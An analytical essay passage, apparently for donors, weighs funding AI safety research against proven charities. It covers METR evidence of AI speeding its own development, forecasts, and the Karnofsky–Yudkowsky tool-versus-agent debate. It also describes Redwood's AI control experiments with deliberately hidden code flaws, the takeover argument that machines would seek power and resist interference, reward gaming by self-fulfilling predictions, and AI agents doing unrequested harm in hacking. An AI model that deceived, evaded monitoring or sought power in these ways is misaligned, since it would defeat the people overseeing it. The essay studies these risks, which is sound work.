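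The same commenter thought that AI could change the world just as much without a single machine of godlike intelligence, if AI systems together did vastly more intellectual work than people do. Another participant asked why growth had to be sustained, when a few days of it might make machines more intelligent than people. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the growth of the world's population since 1800, which was impressive but not a discontinuity. That reply fits the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it. But a donor worried about people losing control needs to know only whether machines will pass the point where that becomes possible, which may come long before they are a thousand times more intelligent than we are.

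### What researchers have measured

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that rises exponentially. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since offered a candidate called the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow back down in 2026 or 2027.

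These tasks are mostly self-contained computer work with clear criteria for success, and a model that fails half the time is of limited use. The best models are also near the limit of what the test can measure. In May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The trend only partly answers Thorstad, because developers have also multiplied the computing power used in training by four to five each year. His pattern, a linear gain from an exponential input, still holds on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that this score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Whether AI has become exponentially more intelligent therefore depends on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

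His argument from Moore's law has so far mattered less than it seemed it would. Companies have made up for slower improvement in chips by buying many more of them, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But companies also need money, electricity and permission to build, and at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

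AI companies have published figures on how much AI now helps to build AI. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic claimed in 2026 that its Claude models had written 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But more code or computing power doesn't necessarily mean better research.

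METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI. People still direct the work, and METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

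This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has serious weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's figure for the share due to AI, perhaps 80 percent, is a guess. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. METR took no payment, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain if investors believed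 in rapid progress.

Anthropic's earlier statements had instead erred toward understatement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

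According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee, some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its rapidly growing spending on computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right, because companies also use a lot of computing power to run experiments and their AI assistants. By one estimate, final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

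### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Faster progress is not yet an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists whose lead author works at METR, call progress self-sustaining if it would go on accelerating with no further increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

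The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to reach the same ability. The economists estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, measured in ECI points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

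Nobody has measured that effect directly. The economists start from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff thought it made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 ECI points. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This gain is below the threshold, and the economists think the staff's estimate is probably too high.

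Their conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it seem. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that number in the same formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's figures suggest, the threshold rises again.

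Newer self-reports of productivity are also higher. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would imply a productivity gain of more than 15 percent per point if the new model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But people judge their own productivity badly, and even an accurate estimate would overstate the effect on research, which also depends on computing power.

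Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the gain in research productivity from an improvement by the increase in difficulty that comes with it. The resulting ratio resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Improvements compound when it is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so a company could double its pace and still be below 1. The ratio can also rise above 1 for a time and fall back as ideas run out. Several companies that learn from one another can be above 1 together even when each is below 1 alone, so a study of Anthropic by itself could miss that improvements are compounding across the group.

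Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the technical studies and concluded that they do not yet show that AI self-improvement reliably accelerates. Even if they did, the acceleration might be limited to work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across the economy.

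### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave 8 percent. Anthropic's recent doubling is well short of a tripling, but it came about three years before the deadline. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

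The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he said the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He judged progress to be several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project. The year before, forecasts had been moving later. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025), the scenario's expected date moved to 2029 during 2025, and forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, from 2030 to 2033. Because these forecasts can move by years within months, they are a poor basis for precise planning.

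The results of researcher surveys also depend on the wording of the questions. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15 percent of those it contacted. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In another survey, 76 percent of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based on present trends, but the question didn't cover whether new approaches would succeed.

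### From transformative AI to catastrophe

None of these forecasts gives the probability of catastrophe. The classic argument that AI could cause one, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, adds two claims to the singularity hypothesis: a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to gain power and to stop people from interfering. If one machine quickly became far more capable than people and other machines, it could impose its goals on the world.

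Thorstad argues that the last step becomes much harder without an explosion. With slower progress, rival companies and governments have time to catch up, so no single system can easily take control. Less powerful systems might cause financial crises, manipulate people or misuse weapons, but none of those is an existential catastrophe. He points out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues from ordinary powers such as hacking, money and social influence, but Thorstad finds that Carlsmith doesn't explain in enough detail how these would together lead to permanent control.

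AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. These incidents are some evidence that capable systems will do harmful things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that such systems could defeat a determined human response.

Expert opinion is the main source of numbers, and here too the wording of the question affects the answer. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so neither answer can be very precise. About 85 percent of the people contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have thought about the subject more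 than the rest.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median AI expert said 3 percent and the median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Participants argued for months without closing the gap. The question left out catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent rule by machines, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. All of these figures already include the chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

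These answers all predate the evidence on self-improvement. A donor may reasonably use any probability from well below 1 percent to 10 percent, and has reason to distrust anyone who claims a much narrower range.

### If the bubble bursts

Bouchard expects AGI eventually but thinks it is far off. In December 2025, Bouchard argued that AI companies were in a financial bubble, that their products had little practical value for business customers, and that optimism about them rested on artificial tests. The essay relied partly on the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to produce another improvement as large as those between generations of OpenAI's GPT models would take about a million times the total training compute. Bouchard compared the forecasters who keep moving their dates to Elon Musk, who every year since 2018 has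 promised self-driving Teslas within about a year. If Bouchard is right, donors have spent money that could have bought bed nets on research into a danger that isn't coming soon.

Recent revenue growth has weakened the commercial part of this argument. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But this growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable, and in a survey of more than 5,000 executives published in 2026, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

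Share prices are in any case an imperfect guide to technology. Internet companies crashed in 2000, and the internet went on to change the economy anyway. High prices prove little either, because, as one commenter on the essay noted, AI could make office workers much more productive and justify them without ever becoming AGI. A crash would still matter, since AI companies rely on investors to pay for computing power and would have to slow down. (It would also shrink the fortunes of some large donors.)

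Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a decade, and that a crash is twice as likely if transformative AI isn't coming in that time than if it is. After a crash, she should lower her estimate to about 5 percent. That is a large change, but it doesn't make the research worthless. She would have the same reason to reconsider if METR's time horizons stopped growing while companies kept adding computing power.

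Another commenter replied to Bouchard that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify what effective altruists spend, which they estimated at a few hundred million dollars a year. Someone else objected that this depends on when AI would otherwise arrive and on how dangerous other threats are, such as nuclear war. They added that some work done in the name of AI safety may increase the danger from AI.

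The reply is right that research can be worth funding even if it will probably prove unnecessary, just as it is sensible to insure a house that will probably never burn down. But 10 percent is the chance of transformative AI, and to get the risk of catastrophe we have to multiply it by the chance that the technology causes one. If that second chance is also 10 percent, the risk is 1 percent, the figure Charles Jones used in his calculation. If the second chance is 1 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent.

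### What the case for funding loses without an explosion

AI could become transformative by spreading gradually through the economy over several decades, without an intelligence explosion. People could still use it to seize power, or hand over so many decisions to it that they couldn't take them back. A donor who gives no weight to the singularity hypothesis can therefore accept the first premise, although she should probably put the chance of catastrophe lower.

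She does have to give up the claim that humanity gets only one attempt, because researchers could learn from failures in weaker systems. She also has much less reason to fear that a single project will suddenly take control of the world.

The case for acting now is also weaker if the danger is far away. Thorstad notes that later generations would then know more about it, have more money to spend on it and perhaps have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. Research on today's systems might be of little use to them, just as safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to modern AI. A donor who expects slow progress therefore has good reasons to buy bed nets now and leave much of the AI research until later.

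But progress could speed up without becoming explosive. If AI development continues at twice its former pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, abilities that would have taken ten years to arrive will take five. People would still have time to learn from mistakes, but only half as much.

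## Whether research done in advance can reduce the danger

Even if a catastrophe is likely, donors have reason to pay for research only if work done beforehand can make it less likely. No trial can show whether such research works, so donors have relied on arguments about what kind of work could help and, more recently, on a short record of its results.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

The best-known criticism of the idea that research done in advance can reduce the danger is Karnofsky's 2012 LessWrong post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky agreed that the danger deserved serious discussion. But he thought the "Friendliness theory" the institute hoped to develop, the mathematical groundwork for its Friendly AI, would most likely have no effect on the danger, and that if it had any effect it would make things worse.

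He imagined that the institute had built such a machine and had a seemingly airtight argument that its goals were safe, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched the machine on. The argument might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, as still happens with security proofs in cryptography after decades of research. The machine's model of the world might also have a fault that appeared only after the machine had changed the world greatly. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them first.

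Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, he expected that very intelligent software could too. People could then use the tool to study how to make agents safe, so they wouldn't need a theory of Friendliness beforehand.

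Finally, he found the institute's picture of the future too specific. He thought ordinary specialised software might transform the world before general AI arrived, or that making a system intelligent and making it helpful might turn out to be the same task. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He put the chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90 percent. If both of his 90 percent figures are right, the theory had less than a 1 percent chance of being relevant and also producing a safe machine.

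He also worried about the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, it avoided tests it might fail, and its people seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much evidence. In 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. Donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a fund and wait for a better option.

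### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, accepted most of the criticism of its management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers, most of whom said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

They conceded less about the research. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and said the institute had spent much of its effort showing people that their first 20 solutions would fail. It had only ever claimed that the theory could reduce the risk. They argued that tools would not remove the need for the theory, because agents are more useful, and even if the first six teams to build general AI were careful and built only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

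Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that an AI that only advises people would need most of the same safety work as one that acts on its own. A programmer would still have to define mathematically what makes a plan good and what counts as explaining it, even though "Show the user a good plan" sounds harmless in English. If the machine scored its reports by their accuracy, it could score well by predicting that a patient will soon die, because the report might drive him to despair and so make itself true. People could not always check the machine's answers, and might have to trust it if it reported that a certain protein would cure cancer. Yudkowsky also denied that most software only advises, since cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs buy and sell without asking anyone.

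Both sides were partly right. Chatbots were at first close to Karnofsky's tools, answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers. Companies then turned them into agents, because a system that acts saves its users more work. A system administrator in the 2012 discussion had described the same progression in his own job. He wrote programs that answered questions, and once a program did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

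Karnofsky was closer to the truth about relevance. Engineers train a modern system on human text and then on judgements of its behaviour, rather than writing its goals as a formula, so it learns to be capable and to be helpful partly through the same process. Theories about choosing the right formula have had little bearing on this training. But engineers still face the wider problem that Yudkowsky described, of getting a system to do what people mean.

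### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and advocating the kind of work he had doubted. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had been puzzled by how few experts shared the institute's worries. He had guessed that they had good reasons, including the difference between tools and agents, but weren't bothering to reply.

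His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how this guess proved wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then made much the same case as the institute, and Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise.

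Progress in AI also weakened his earlier argument. In reinforcement learning, a good agent might be easier to build than a good tool, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. The history of philanthropy changed his view of speculative projects more generally.

Most of this evidence concerns whether the danger was real and whether experts had an answer to it, and very little shows that research would help. If nobody has refuted a warning, that is a good reason to look for remedies, but it doesn't provide a remedy. Karnofsky's change of mind therefore supports the first premise, and the claim that the problem was neglected, better than it supports the second premise.

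He also still had some sympathy for donors who preferred proven charities. In a conversation published by MIRI (2014), he said he had thought many of MIRI's supporters were unreasonable in how they compared it with the Against Malaria Foundation. Two years later he still rejected the claim that someone who cares about future generations can't rationally give to GiveWell's top charities. For people with little time to investigate, he considered it "highly defensible" to prefer those charities to more speculative work.

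### Early work and late work

Even useful research can come too early. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype and became a major donor to AI safety, said he would like to see "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would secretly monitor an AI and shut it down if it misbehaved. He admitted that nobody knew how long it would be before they might be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was his problem with the idea. Companies now monitor their AI agents, but often with other language models, which nobody could have built in 2011. Tallinn's idea was sound, but detailed engineering work on it at that time would have been wasted.

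*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains when different kinds of work are most valuable. Ord's main reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see a distant danger only vaguely. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers also have better tools.

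Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, people should find out before it has gone far. A researcher who learns a skill early has longer to use it. New members of a movement recruit others, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement might yield a hundred hours of work later. Research also has "serial depth", meaning that some steps can't begin until others are finished. Ord was least sure about this last point, since examples from business suggested delays of only a couple of years.

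When he wrote, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With about 25 years to go, he thought specific research might have less than a tenth of its later value, while recruitment or a change of direction might have ten times their later value. These figures, which he offered only as plausible guesses, imply a hundredfold difference in value between two ways of using the same hour.

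Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, pointed out a reason to do some direct work early anyway. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger comes in ten years, after people have done 1,000 researcher-years of work, and a 90 percent chance that it comes in thirty, after they have done 100,000. Suppose also that each doubling of the total work removes the same amount of risk, so an extra researcher-year removes 100 times as much risk if the danger comes early. After weighting by probability, the early case still adds about eleven times as much to the value of that extra year as the late case does (10 percent of 1/1,000 against 90 percent of 1/100,000). Most of the value of working now therefore comes from the early case, even though it is unlikely, because few people will have worked on the problem by then.

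In January 2026 an Effective Altruism Forum moderator revived discussion of Ord's paper and asked whether the past decade's choices had been right. One commenter thought the movement should have invested more in growth, because it still had too little talent and influence for the biggest problems. Another agreed, largely because they thought people who expected AI soon had too much influence on the debate. A few comments are weak evidence about a whole decade, but Ord's reasoning now supports different work than it did in 2014. If the greatest danger is a few years away, researchers can study systems much like those that will matter, while a student recruited today may not finish her training in time. If the danger is decades away, the 2014 advice still applies.

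### Comparing routes or backing one

Broad study is mostly what Ord called course setting, so it is most useful before people have committed to a route. Suppose there are four equally likely routes to transformative AI, and that spending a whole research budget on the right one would remove 8 percent of the danger, while work on a wrong one would achieve nothing. Spending the whole budget on one route would then remove 2 percent on average, and broad study would have to do better than that.

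Now suppose a donor first spends a fifth of the budget comparing the routes. If she then picks the right one, the rest of the money can remove only 6.4 percent of the danger. The comparison is therefore worth funding if it raises her chance of picking correctly from 25 percent to just over 31 percent, which seems a modest requirement. Dividing the money among all four routes would be no better than betting on one, unless the first dollars on each route did more than the later ones. It could be much worse if each route needed a large team before anyone made progress.

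The history of the subject makes the requirement look harder to meet. Companies built very large neural networks trained on human text, which none of the four strategies from the 2011 debate anticipated. A donor who had funded Friendly AI, brain emulation or biological enhancement would have prepared for the wrong technology, and a comparison of all four strategies would also have missed the right one. Broad study could have helped mainly if someone had kept updating the list of strategies as evidence came in.

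A broad programme is also harder to judge. In his 2012 exchange with the institute, Karnofsky noted that an organisation with a narrow task can set dates for its results, and critics can check whether those results are correct. An organisation that aims at the whole problem gives donors less to evaluate, so he wanted stronger evidence of its general competence. Comparison is also shallower, because many difficulties appear only when someone tries to build something. As a commenter on Ord's paper put it, concrete research teaches people things that no amount of abstract theorising would.

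In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, was shifting its emphasis to mathematics, though it also worked on strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to write up open technical problems while his colleagues organised workshops. A critic in that year's discussions feared that humanity would go through the transition with only two or three people having thought hard about how to make it turn out well. Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, and that it had for years paid a researcher who worked mostly on that subject.

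### Can safety work keep pace?

Safety research may also speed up AI, because people who understand a system better can often make it more capable. Paul Christiano proposed a test for such cases in the discussion under *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. He would tentatively favour a project if it sped up the start of serious safety work twice as much as it sped up the arrival of AI, and he would consider a ratio of ten a clear win.

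Suppose serious safety work will begin ten years before dangerous AI arrives, and a project brings the AI forward by one month and the safety work forward by two. Safety researchers would gain a month. If the project brought the safety work forward by only 1.1 months, they would gain just three days, while the rest of the world would lose a month to improve its laws and institutions. Christiano once thought this ratio of 1.1 was enough, but a short discussion with a colleague persuaded him to require a higher one.

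He took Wei Dai to be saying that no ratio would be high enough. Wei Dai replied that AI abilities would come in spurts, each with a new kind of design, and that much of the safety work couldn't begin until researchers knew the design. Careful developers would have to stop after each spurt to make the new systems safe. Others would not wait, either because they cared only about the near future or because they thought their own values were easy to build in. Since software is easy to copy, even a short delay could give less careful developers most of the new wealth and influence. Wei Dai thought only a "singleton", a single authority able to govern the whole world, could prevent this.

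Christiano accepted that such an authority could help by blocking a dangerous technology, but said the same was true of dangers from biology or physics, so this didn't show that nothing else would work. He asked for a reason, beyond intuition and a few examples, to believe that the problems were so hard.

The ratio test measures whether researchers will have more time, but not whether developers will use what they find. Suppose a team finds a way to make a new kind of system safe, but applying it takes six months and every company releases its system after three. More research might speed up the method, or an agreement might delay the releases. Wei Dai's argument is therefore a reason to fund work on how companies and governments could wait for one another, which is part of broad study but not of narrow technical research. It is a weaker reason to give up on technical work, since a faster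 safety method also makes waiting easier.

### What donors have bought

The clearest early result of the funding was more attention to the field. Donors helped pay for the Oxford institute where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and the book and the Puerto Rico conference helped persuade Karnofsky, who had been a critic, to become a funder. After Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in 2015, Open Philanthropy added money to the same competition. The field grew much larger, as Ord recommended, but that growth does not show whether it has made anyone safer.

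Some technical work has changed how people build or test AI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a person pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. From about 900 such judgements, the robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way of training chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI was then a non-profit funded by donations, although nobody can say which donor's money paid for this result.

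Redwood Research, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded, studied how to get useful work from an AI that might be trying to deceive its users. In experiments published in 2023, GPT-4 wrote programs, some with deliberately hidden flaws, and a weaker but more trustworthy model helped choose which ones people should inspect. Researchers call this approach "AI control", and the British government's AI Security Institute later formed a team to work on it. METR, another non-profit, relies largely on donations, and its time horizons have become some of the main evidence on how fast AI is improving.

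Other research did worse. In 2017 an Open Philanthropy reviewer gave MIRI's mathematical work on reliable agents perhaps a 25 percent chance of ever being applicable. The reviewer thought well of MIRI's staff, but considered other research more promising and found few AI researchers who supported MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $3.75 million later that year. In 2020 MIRI announced that the new research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and it has since put most of its effort into warning policymakers and the public.

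Independent reviews of grants are rare. In 2021 the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had gone worse, and he had too little information to judge the other six. This is a respectable result for speculative grants, but Sempere compared them with what the funders expected, and a project can meet expectations without reducing the chance of catastrophe.

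The record therefore shows that funding can produce methods that developers adopt and measurements that people use. But it contains no estimate of *r*, the fraction of the danger that research removes, that deserves as much confidence as GiveWell places in a 45 percent reduction in malaria cases.

### Did safety money speed up AI?

Human feedback made chatbots safer in some ways, but it also made them pleasant and useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users. The success of ChatGPT brought investors and competitors into the industry. Christiano's best-known result may have brought AI forward by more than half as much as it brought forward serious work on safety, in which case it failed his own test. His defenders can reply that companies would have found some way to make their models follow instructions anyway, since they had strong commercial reasons to try.

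The most disputed grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy promised in 2017 to pay OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety work. He disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. Those ties gave him unusually good knowledge of the organisation but made it harder for him to judge the grant impartially.

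The $30 million grant would be nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations. People who think the grant did little to speed up AI compare it instead with the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's backers had announced. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the grant was a trivial part of OpenAI's resources. If the grant sped up AI, it must therefore have done so mostly by helping OpenAI through its early years, or by making it more respectable to people who cared about safety and might otherwise have worked elsewhere.

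The board seat gave its holder real but fragile power. When Karnofsky left in 2021, Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Several of OpenAI's safety-minded researchers had already left to found Anthropic, which does a lot of safety research but also competes to build the most capable models.

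Nobody can say with confidence whether the grant reduced the danger, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without it or what the safety researchers there would have done instead. The case does show that the harm Wei Dai feared could happen in practice. A donor can reduce that risk by favoring groups that test, monitor or study AI over companies that build it, though even tests and monitors help developers sell their products.

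### What "before" can mean in late 2026

In 2011, people could imagine studying all the routes to transformative AI before anyone had gone far along one. Companies are now well along one route, so research can be done in advance only of particular steps. A company might wait for a study's results before training a much more capable system, releasing one it has already trained, or letting AI direct the research on its successors.

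Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries to control the pace of AI development at this stage. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. These steps may give researchers better information, but they don't oblige any company to slow down.

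Pausing AI development wouldn't reduce the danger much by itself. If companies paused for a year and nobody used that year to test the systems or agree on rules, they would resume with nearly the same risks. Research and delay are therefore worth more together than separately, so a donor who expects a pause has more reason to fund studies that could be ready when it starts.

Delay also does harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are alive today. Many of them will die of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and in many of the paper's models the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is a very generous assumption, a year's pause would benefit existing people only if it cut the chance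 of everyone dying by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. A pause could easily do that if researchers used it to fix a known fault, but it might not if they had no idea what to look for.

### When AI does the safety research

Karnofsky suggested that an intelligent tool could help with the safety problem. That now looks less speculative, because AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that build them. If AI can soon do most safety research too, the work that donors now pay people to do may lose much of its value.

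Suppose human researchers produce one unit of safety work a year, and that in two years AI systems will produce ten. An extra year of human work today would then save about five weeks of AI work. That may still be valuable if those five weeks come just before a catastrophe, but a donor would often do better to wait and pay for computing power to run AI researchers.

Some human work keeps its value because people need it before they can rely on AI. They have to decide which problems the AI should solve and how they would recognise a wrong answer. Computers can check many results in programming and mathematics, but safety is harder to check. A system that seems safe in every test may behave differently once it has more power, and a persuasive report on its safety might come from the system whose honesty is in doubt. As in Yudkowsky's example of the cancer cure, people cannot verify the answer,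 but here the question is whether the AI itself is safe.

The same automation also speeds up research that makes AI more capable. If it makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety research gains no advantage, and if capability research is easier to check, safety research falls behind. Funding better ways to check safety results could therefore have a lasting effect even if AI soon does most of the research. Funding efforts to persuade companies to direct more of their AI labour to safety could too, but donors can't match what the companies spend on computing, so the result would depend largely on what the companies decide.

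## How many lives are at stake and how much small chances should count

The third premise is that the stakes are so large that even a small reduction in the danger is worth a great deal. How large they are depends mostly on whose lives a donor counts. She can count only people alive today, or also everyone who might live over the next million years or more. Including future people makes the number of lives vastly larger and raises much harder philosophical questions.

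### Counting only people alive now

At the usual rough price of $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so $1 billion of research saves as many people in expectation if it lowers the chance of everybody dying by 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.0024 percentage points, or 1 in 41,000. If nets cost $15,000 per life, a reduction of 1 in 123,000 is enough.

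Whether this is a lot to ask depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance is 1 percent, the research has to remove about one part in 410 of the danger. At 0.1 percent it has to remove one part in 41, and at 10 percent only one part in 4,100. (These are chances of everybody dying. A catastrophe that left people alive but powerless would count for less in this sum.)

Counting years instead of lives makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a child saved by a net lives another 60 years, while the average person alive today has 40 left. The research then has to save one and a half times as many people, which takes a cut of about 1 in 27,000. If the catastrophe came in twenty years, many of today's people would already have died and the rest would be older, so the average loss might be 24 years and the required cut about 1 in 16,000. But this count leaves out the more than two billion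 people who would have been born in the meantime.

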